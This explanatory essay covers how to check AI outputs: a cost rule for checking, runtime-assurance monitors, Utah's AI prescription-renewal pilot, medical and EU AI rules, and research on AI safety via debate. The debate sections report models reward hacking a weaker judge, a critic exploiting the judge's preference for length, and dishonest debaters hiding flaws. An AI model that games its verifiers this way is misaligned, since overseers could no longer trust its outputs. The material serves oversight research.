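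More computation can give a better signal. On school mathematics, having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers gave an AUC of about 0.90 for pairs of models that differed in accuracy by more than 5 points. Asking the second model whether the answer was right gave 0.60.

### Deciding what to check

A score like this can help people decide which outputs to check. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and experts have time to check 2,000. They would find about 100 errors by choosing outputs at random and about 240 by choosing those with the strongest warnings. The second figure assumes that the AUC is 0.727 and that the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width.

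About 260 errors would remain among the 8,000 unchecked outputs, or about 3%. These errors have weaker warning signs, and they include many that both models rate as plausible. Unlike a proof checker, a confidence score reflects only features that accompanied past errors, so a right answer and a wrong one can get the same score.

The score can also become less accurate when the system or its inputs change. To detect this, experts should spend part of their time checking a random sample of outputs with weak warnings, as auditors of a document search have to sample the discarded documents.

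## When should a system be used without a check on every output?

If experts can check only some outputs, they should start with those that carry the strongest warnings. Sometimes they could check every output, but preventing the errors would not be worth the time and money. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the system's error rate, the quality of the check and the loss from a wrong output.

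### A cost rule

Let c be the cost of one check, R the cost of rejecting a right output, and L the loss when someone relies on a wrong one. Without checks, errors cost eL per output on average. With a check on every output, the average cost is

c + (1 − e)rR + eaL

The first term is the check itself, the second covers right outputs that it rejects, and the third covers wrong outputs that it accepts. Checking pays if this total is less than eL, or

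c + (1 − e)rR < e(1 − a)L

Suppose a check costs $20, rejecting a correct output costs $50, and a wrong output costs $10,000. The check accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones.

| Error rate | Cost of checking, per output | Loss prevented, per output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $22.50 | $90 |
| 0.25% | $22.50 | $22.50 |
| 0.1% | $22.50 | $9 |

Checking every output is not worthwhile when the error rate is below about 0.25%. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system is below that rate takes about 1,200 cases without an error. If one error turns up, it takes about 1,900 cases in total.

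Even a good system may fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 30% chance of getting through 1,200 cases without an error. The people judging the trial also need to catch more errors than the ordinary check does. If they too miss 10% of the errors, the trial needs about 1,330 cases in which they find none.

A decision-maker who only wants the lowest expected cost could stop checking sooner. If they initially considered every error rate equally likely, they would expect a rate below 0.25% after about 400 cases without an error. Waiting for 1,200 is a precaution against a lucky run, and its value depends on how bad it would be to stop too early.

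The rule works better for groups of outputs than for a whole system. Suppose a tenth of the outputs have an error rate of 2% and the rest have a rate of 0.05%. The overall rate is 0.245%, so applying the rule to the whole system would mean checking nothing. But checking only the riskier tenth would save about $15,800 per 1,000 outputs.

### Where the rule fails

The rule uses an average loss, which doesn't show whether a few errors would be disastrous. An average of $10,000 could mean that every error costs $10,000, or that one error in 10,000 costs $100 million and the others cost nothing. A company that could survive many $10,000 losses might be bankrupted by a single $100 million loss, and a trial of 1,200 cases would almost certainly not include an error that large. If an error kills someone, savings on other cases can't make up for it.

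Errors that occur together cause a similar problem. A system with an error rate of 0.1% might get one output in 1,000 wrong every day, or every output wrong on one day in 1,000. The rule treats both cases alike, but a pharmacy chain that could correct a few wrong prescriptions a week could not cope with 10,000 in one morning. Checking a small random sample every day would reveal such a failure quickly.

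The rule also assumes that whoever decides whether to check bears the losses. Suppose a company pays only $1,000 of the $10,000 loss and its customers bear the rest. Checking is then worth its cost to the company only when the error rate is above about 2.5%, instead of 0.25%. At an error rate of 2%, dropping the check would save the company about $4 per output and cost its customers $162. Catalini and colleagues describe this incentive for unverified work in general. Making the company liable for the full loss would remove the incentive, but only if injured customers can find out what went wrong and prove it.

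### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the *Simplex architecture*, which lets engineers use a controller they can't fully verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which it could not recover. *Runtime assurance* is the general name for this approach.

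For example, suppose a robot vehicle is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second. Before the next check, the complex controller could accelerate at up to 3 m/s², bringing the vehicle 1 metre closer and raising its speed to 10.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 10.6 metres. The monitor therefore has to brake as soon as the wall is within about 11.6 metres.

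This guarantee holds whatever the complex controller does, so a neural network could fill that role without anyone proving how it behaves. The monitor checks only whether the vehicle can still stop after a command, not whether the command is the best one. Engineers can then use ordinary statistics to measure how well the complex controller drives, because its remaining mistakes make the trip slower or less comfortable.

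Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. In an experiment called Telelab, Sha's group let people upload their own software over the internet, including software with deliberate bugs, to balance an upside-down pendulum. When the pendulum began to wobble too much, the system switched off the uploaded program and restored the balance. The experiment worked without anyone inspecting the uploaded code, but engineers understand the physics of a pendulum very well.

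The approach can also reduce the amount of testing. Showing directly that a machine fails on fewer than one in a million trips takes about 3 million trips without a failure. If the complex controller causes danger on fewer than one trip in 1,000, and the monitor and backup fail fewer than one time in 1,000 when needed, the combined rate is below one in a million. Showing each of those two rates takes only about 3,000 tests without a failure. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and a broken sensor that gives both the controller and the monitor false readings would make them fail together.

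The monitor's model of the machine may also be wrong. If a wet road halved the vehicle's braking power, it would need 20 metres to stop and would hit the wall. Learned controllers can also come to depend on runtime assurance. In a 2022 study, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained controllers with and without it, and found that some of those trained with it behaved less safely without it.

Many tasks have no safe fallback. A vehicle can usually stop, but refusing to renew a patient's blood thinner may lead to a stroke, and renewing it may lead to dangerous bleeding. Other tasks have no simple test for danger. A short program can compare a distance with a limit, but it can't recognise every piece of harmful medical advice. In such cases the fallback is usually a person, who costs more and takes longer to respond than a program.

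### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing when doctors can stop checking every decision of a medical AI system. On 6 January 2026, the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside particular state rules to gather evidence about a new product.

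A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The system compares this with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it approves 30, 60 or 90 more days of the same medicine. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must refer complex or contradictory cases to a doctor.

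The signed agreement, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases.

| Phase | Original scope | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
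| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists measures for judging each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but its description of the phases sets no minimum values for them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample, but the agreement requires a review of every decision.

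Accounts also differ on what the threshold of 250 refers to. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) and the signed agreement both refer to patients, while others have written of 250 renewals in each class of drugs. The state has changed the rule since the agreement was signed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve the move to phase two.

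The new rule requires much more evidence. The agreement originally listed 192 medicines in nine classes. If the groups follow these classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the medicines leave phase one. A commonly used group, such as medicines for high blood pressure, could advance long before a rarer one.

### How often doctors agreed with the system

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

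The system referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor. The doctors agreed with 69% of these referrals and called the rest overly cautious, so the system needlessly referred about 9% of all requests. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of these requests. Doing so could also let more unsuitable renewals through.

The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor saw only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

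*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's presentation to its medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another. This suggests that many of the disagreements with the system were ordinary differences of opinion. But agreement is a poor way to measure a very low error rate. If two doctors disagree about roughly one renewal in eleven, their verdicts can't show whether the system is wrong in one case in 400.

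The disagreements so far seem to have concerned small risks. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the company had rated the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

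The cost rule shows why the severity of errors matters. Suppose 3% of the recommended renewals are wrong and the other figures are the same as in the earlier example. Checking every renewal would be worth the cost if the average loss from a wrong one were more than about $830. Most wrong renewals of an allergy medicine would probably cost less than that, but a single wrong renewal of a blood thinner could cost far more.

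### What 250 reviewed cases can show

If doctors found all 250 renewals in a group appropriate, up to about 1.2% of later ones could still be inappropriate. That is almost five times the break-even rate in the cost example. If they found seven of the 250 inappropriate, which is close to the 3% in the early results, the upper limit would be about 5.2%.

A sample of 250 can reveal a common fault, such as regularly ignoring drug interactions, but an error that affects one renewal in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing in it. Under the original plan, doctors would have reviewed the decisions for 1,250 patients by the end of phase two. If they had found no errors, and each patient is treated as one case, the upper limit on the error rate would have been 0.24%, just below the break-even rate. But for 1,000 of those patients, doctors would have reviewed the decision after the system had sent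 the prescription to the pharmacy.

Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group is an improvement, but a group can still contain very different medicines. Blood thinners, for example, include both aspirin and rivaroxaban, a stronger drug. If only ten of the 250 prescriptions were for rivaroxaban, and all ten decisions were good, the upper limit on the error rate for that drug would still be 26%.

A larger sample would not help the doctors catch errors caused by missing information, because they judged whether renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer and the system didn't ask the right question, the doctor might make the same mistake as the system. In Groningen, by contrast, planners made separate plans for every fifth patient, although they relied on the same scans as the system.

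Access to the patient's ordinary medical records would make the review more independent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require such access for the pilot, and the state's presentation lists improved health-record requirements among its changes. Following patients after renewal would help too, because two doctors can agree on a decision that later turns out badly.

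The sampling in phase three would mainly detect changes in the error rate. Suppose the system makes 10,000 renewals a month and doctors review 5% of them. At an error rate of 0.1%, about ten renewals a month would be wrong, and the sample would include one every two months on average. If an update raised the rate to 2%, the sample would probably include about ten errors in the first month. That should be enough to raise an alarm, but about 190 other patients would already have received a wrong renewal.

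### Objections and current status

The strongest opposition came from the state's medical board, which learned of the agreement only after it took effect. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter of 20 April, and 11 of its 14 members signed a recommendation to suspend it immediately. The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) argued that the pilot met the standard of care because a doctor still reviewed every renewal.

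That argument covers only phase one, but many of the objections concern what comes later. Alan Smith, a family doctor who heads the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that when he sees patients after six months, their circumstances have often changed. A blood thinner that was safe can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians also objects to any system that approves renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

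Stanford Law School adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions as an occasion to see patients and check for other problems. Losing these visits would not show up in agreement rates, because each renewal could be appropriate while the patient's overall care got worse. Detecting that would require comparing patients with and without the system.

Critics also wanted more evidence before the launch. The company had compared its system with doctors in 500 urgent telehealth visits. The system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new illness is a different task from renewing an existing prescription, and Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first.

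The case for the pilot is that the present system also harms patients. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal, and patients who can't get a renewal may go without their medicine. In the cost rule, this harm is part of R, the cost of rejecting a right output. If a delayed renewal costs a patient much more than $50, a check that often causes delays is harder to justify, but one that rarely does would avoid much of this cost.

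Since the launch, the state has set up a working group with the medical board, arranged for outside validation of the company's data and had the liability terms clarified. It also removed two ingredients from the list of medicines: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

Seven months after the launch, Utah's pilot was still in phase one, so it had produced no evidence about renewals without prior review. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026. According to the state's FAQ, which reports no decision yet, the office must decide on any continuation.

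Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported in October that Utah had approved three more pilots, for other treatments, which could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. The rules for pilots that start new treatments are stricter than Doctronic's. Two doctors must review each prescription at first, and a company can apply to move on only if agreement reaches at least 95% across hundreds of cases and an automatic safety stop has never failed.

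These newer rules also resemble runtime assurance, because a severe adverse event or critical failure stops the autonomous service and doctors go back to reviewing everything. Unlike the vehicle's monitor, this safeguard may act only after someone has been harmed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy partly allows for this by being less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do great or irreversible harm.

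### When US law relies on the clinician

US law treats some medical software more lightly if a clinician can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a mammogram or a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as treatment guidelines.
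3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains the fourth condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. To meet it, a developer should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it uses and how well it performed in validation. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this condition because the clinician has no time for a review.

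The law thus lets the FDA demand less evidence for software whose outputs can be checked case by case. Allix5 doesn't qualify for this exemption because it analyses mammograms, so its manufacturer had to provide studies of groups of women. A program that compares a patient's medicines with published guidelines and shows the relevant passages might qualify without such studies.

But someone who can review the basis of advice may still be unable to tell whether it is right. A doctor can see which facts went into a heart-risk score and how the formula combined them, yet can't tell whether 10% is the right risk for this patient. The test also doesn't measure what share of wrong recommendations clinicians accept, and automation bias can make that share high.

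In phase three, Doctronic's system would have trouble meeting the third and fourth conditions, because no clinician would review most renewals before they reached a pharmacy. The company regards its service as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Its executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, but stressed its commitment to innovation.

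### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires both human oversight and evidence of performance for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that score individuals' credit and many AI-based medical devices.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. It generally doesn't require them to check every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

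Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must perform consistently throughout its life at an appropriate level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the developer measured it. The article sets no numerical limit, so the acceptable error rate depends on the use. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, which allows for designs like Simplex.

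A lender that uses AI to score applicants would therefore need both evidence about the system's accuracy across many loans and a person who can overrule it in individual cases. That person could correct a wrong income figure but could not check whether a refused applicant would have repaid. For such decisions, most of the protection against a bad model has to come from Article 15.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In 2026 an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

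## Can a hard-to-check output be made easy to check?

The cost rule takes the price and error rates of a check as given, but people can sometimes lower both by changing what they ask an AI system to deliver. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a developer who trains a language model to write legal contracts. Each training label requires someone to judge whether a long contract is right. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so the judge would have to read every clause carefully. Training takes so many labels that no developer could pay lawyers to read all the contracts in full.

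### Certificates, parts and critics

The developer could ask the model for a certificate or a formal version of the contract. A program could then check that every defined term has a definition and that every cross-reference points to an existing part of the contract. But it couldn't check whether a clause is fair or whether a court would read it as intended, because neither property has a formal specification.

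Interactive proofs don't solve this problem directly. The sumcheck protocol rewrites a formula as a polynomial, and nobody knows how to rewrite a lawyer's judgement that way. Computer scientists model such judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that gives answers without showing how it reached them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs, including Shamir's theorem about PSPACE, can fail for computations that consult an oracle.

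Another approach is to break the judgement into small parts. A reviewer who can't assess a whole contract may be able to answer 1,000 questions about single clauses, but this doesn't reduce the total work by much. It can also miss faults that involve several clauses, since 1,000 clauses form 499,500 pairs, any of which might contain a contradiction. Checking only a sample of the clauses would take less time, but it would probably miss a single bad clause.

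A second AI system, the critic, can read the whole contract and point to one clause, so that the reviewer reads only that clause and whatever it conflicts with. Suppose the critic finds a real flaw in 80% of bad contracts, and the reviewer recognises 90% of those flaws. Then the check rejects 72% of bad contracts, so *a* is 28%. If the critic also raises false alarms and the reviewer believes some of them, *r* goes up.

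### How a debate narrows the question

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei combined decomposition and criticism in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides which one is right, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that true claims would be easier to defend than false ones, so that both systems would learn to be honest. The only experiment at the time was a basic one with images of handwritten digits.

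Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate about a large change to a program might go:

1. The AI system that wrote the code defends it. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library.
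4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The opponent replies that the company runs a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up a version number.

A judge can settle a very long argument by checking a single disputed step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a method called *cross-examination*. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts her work or points to one step, and the judge checks whether that step follows from its inputs. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can point to it. The judge will reject any objection to a correct step.

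For a computation with about a million simple logical operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob disputes. Three more bits give that step's result and its two inputs. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit.

That calculation assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists what debate requires of real AI systems: training must give them the right incentives to argue, they must be equally capable, and one of them must be truthful. If Bob is too weak to find the flaw, or gains nothing by pointing it out, the judge will never hear about it. The judge must also decide the disputed step correctly.

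### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can lose the debate even if he is honest and as capable as his opponent. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments* problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that x isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten groups and claims of each group that it contains no actual factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which, and that may be infeasible. If he guesses, Alice divides the group he picked into ten smaller ones, and he will probably end up disputing a claim that is true. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, arguments like this also arose without prompting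 in earlier experiments, so the problem isn't confined to number theory.

*Doubly-efficient debate*, from the 2023 paper with the contract example, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in enough detail that a careful person with enough time could check every step. Bob can then point to any flaw as a specific bad step, and finding it takes him not much more work than an honest solution would. The judge has to assess only a fixed number of steps, however long the contract is. The researchers also checked one of their main theorems in Lean.

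But writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work. In the programming example, the author would have to explain why every piece of code works and answer every plausible objection in advance. And people judge debates only during training. Afterwards, users rely on Alice's output unless Bob objects, so any flaw Bob misses reaches them.

*Prover-estimator debate* lets Bob express doubt without finding the flaw. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge the last one. In each round, Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, and she gains only if she got the direction right.

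Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller parts in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

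Bob could also use low probabilities to attack an honest argument, so the protocol requires Alice's argument to be *stable*. This means that if each part flips between true and false with probability at most ε, the conclusion flips with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. For an argument with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

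If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she will lose. The protocol therefore rejects some right answers to keep out wrong ones, which raises *r* and lowers *a*. The main theorem was wrong at first because its definition of stability didn't work, but it has since been corrected. Even the corrected guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice could still win with a false answer to some of them.

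### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes that last limitation but keeps the stability requirement. Alice again splits her claim into parts. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one part to debate further.

For example, suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it, and she counts two-thirds of the papers as support. If fewer than half actually support it, at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly on her list. These make up at least a quarter of the list, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of exposing her by checking one random paper from it. If he checks 11, his chance is at least about 96%. If Alice counted only 50 of 99 papers as support, Bob would win by pointing out that a single error could overturn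 her conclusion.

The chance of catching a false claim shrinks when an argument has several levels. With three levels like the one above, each debate has at least a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing the false claim, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance. That is still far less work than examining every claim at the lowest level, where there could be 99³, or about 970,000.

This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. To handle more fragile arguments, researchers would need to assume something about how people judge.

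### What happens when people and models judge debates

Training may not find a winning honest strategy even when one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from verdicts. The paper constructs cases where opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

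Errors by the judge can also cause more mistakes in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. In ordinary learning, a good learner is shown the right answer after each prediction, apart from a few wrong labels, and in the long run it makes only slightly more mistakes than there are wrong labels. In debate, the number of mistakes can be many times the number of misjudged debates, and Lechner and colleagues show that for some problems this factor is arbitrarily large.

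In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one side, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. They also tested AI models as judges.

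| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people with a weighted vote, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, but 42% still chose the false statement afterwards, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The people who read debates started with fewer right answers than those who talked to a single adviser, so part of the 16-point rise may be chance. After the debate, they were about 9 points ahead of the adviser group. The results for AI judges varied by model and setting, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant.

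Style can sway human judges too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that slanted rhetoric moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that a critic helps an AI judge under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Of the five pairs of models tested on programming and logic puzzles, three met both conditions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

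For those three pairs, adding a critic reduced the judge's false acceptance rate *a* by 7 to 10 percentage points, while *r* hardly changed. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. For the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions on answers of known quality before relying on a critic.

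The debaters in all these experiments had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge as the reward. Without a critic, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also acted as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

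The stability may matter more than the extra two points. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early trials, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate as a result. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think such exploitation is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

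### One AI system and a random sample of judgements

Chen and colleagues do without the second debater. Their method works when a conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small fraction d of the human judgements behind it changed. The simplest version has five steps:

1. The AI system does the whole task and records every judgement it relied on, for example 100,000 short questions with the answers a person would give.
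2. It sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of this list, so it can't change the list later.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that its conclusion follows from the recorded answers.
4. The verifier picks some entries at random, and the system reveals them.
5. A person answers the same questions, and the verifier accepts the conclusion if all the answers match.

If at most a fraction d of the recorded answers are wrong, the conclusion is still right. If more are wrong, the verifier will probably find one with on the order of 1/d random spot checks. For d = 1%, about 300 checks are enough by the 3/n rule, because if 1% of the answers are wrong, that many checks will miss all of them only about 5% of the time.

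Here the sample lets a checker judge one particular output, not just estimate the system's error rate. The cryptographic proof shows that the conclusion comes from the list, and robustness makes a few errors in the list harmless.

The claim about published papers shows how the method compares with debate. For the conclusion to be false, at least a sixth of all the papers would have to be wrongly listed, so a verifier who picked papers at random would need 17 checks for a 95% chance of finding an error. Bob needed only 11, because he looked only at the papers Alice counted as support. Li and colleagues' protocol includes this kind of targeted sampling. It also lets Alice choose how to split her claims during the debate, while the single-prover method needs a description of the whole computation in advance.

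No method of this kind can work for every task. In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that a single prover can't give efficient proofs for every computation that relies on an oracle. If the conclusion depends on every judgement, one false judgement can change it, so the verifier would have to check them all.

The contract is such a case if a single bad clause can ruin it. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't help much against a dishonest system. Suppose three people would assess each of 1,000 clauses. The system could get a bad clause accepted by falsifying two of the 3,000 answers. The verifier would need about 2,330 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, which is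 more work than having someone read each clause once.

The method suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, such as a review of many studies. A developer could also use it for a more modest claim about the contract, such as that at least 95% of the clauses are clearly worded. If the system rates 99% of them as clear, a few wrong ratings won't matter.

The version above is secure only against systems with realistic computing power. The versions secure against unlimited computing power need more checks when some judgements depend on earlier ones. Another protocol needs only one check, but it requires the oracle's answers to follow a simple polynomial. This is possible for a database but has no obvious equivalent for human judgement.

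Chen and colleagues haven't tested the protocols in practice, and they leave open which real tasks are robust. Their verifier must also know what computation the AI system is supposed to carry out, even if the verifier is too weak to do it itself, so the method doesn't cover tasks that people don't know how to do at all.

### Training answers that a weaker verifier can follow

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a stronger prover learns to convince it. Hammond and Adam-Day describe an experiment in which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained language models this way. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

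But Hammond and Adam-Day prove that in the simplest version of the game, where the prover sends only one message, the best outcome may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. They also consider training the verifier to reduce its worst error instead of its average error.

Making answers checkable can reduce their accuracy, as it did when Amit and colleagues trained a small model to prove that the greatest common divisors it computed were correct. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, using a weaker judge instead of the true answers lowered peak accuracy by 4.7 percentage points without a critic and by 2.6 points with one. Training with the critic was also slower, partly because only half of each batch of examples trained the model to solve problems.

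Verifiers can also learn from examples without playing against a prover. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many examples it takes to learn to check step-by-step reasoning. Suppose there are a million candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. To find one that errs on at most 1% of solutions, with 95% confidence, a developer needs

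(1/0.01) × (ln 1,000,000 + ln 20) ≈ 1,700

solutions, each with a label that shows the first faulty step, if there is one.

This guarantee covers only solutions like the ones in the training data. If a model is given the step that the verifier rejected, it can replace that step and try again until the verifier accepts the solution. Its later attempts may differ considerably from the training examples, so the 1% limit no longer applies to them.

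Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger verifier, which they call *trustable*. For most problems, it must reject every faulty solution, whoever wrote it and however many attempts came before. Learning one takes a similar number of examples if there are finitely many possible reasoning steps and each problem comes with a complete list of the reference solutions the verifier should accept. The verifier may then reject correct reasoning that differs from those solutions. If each problem comes with only one of many correct solutions, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, which here would raise it from thousands to millions.

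A trustable verifier combines statistical and per-case evidence. It may fail on a few problems, and users can't tell which, so its guarantee across problems is statistical. On every other problem, it works like a sound per-case check and rejects every wrong answer, no matter how many a model submits.

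## Can AI be supervised well where only its average performance is known?

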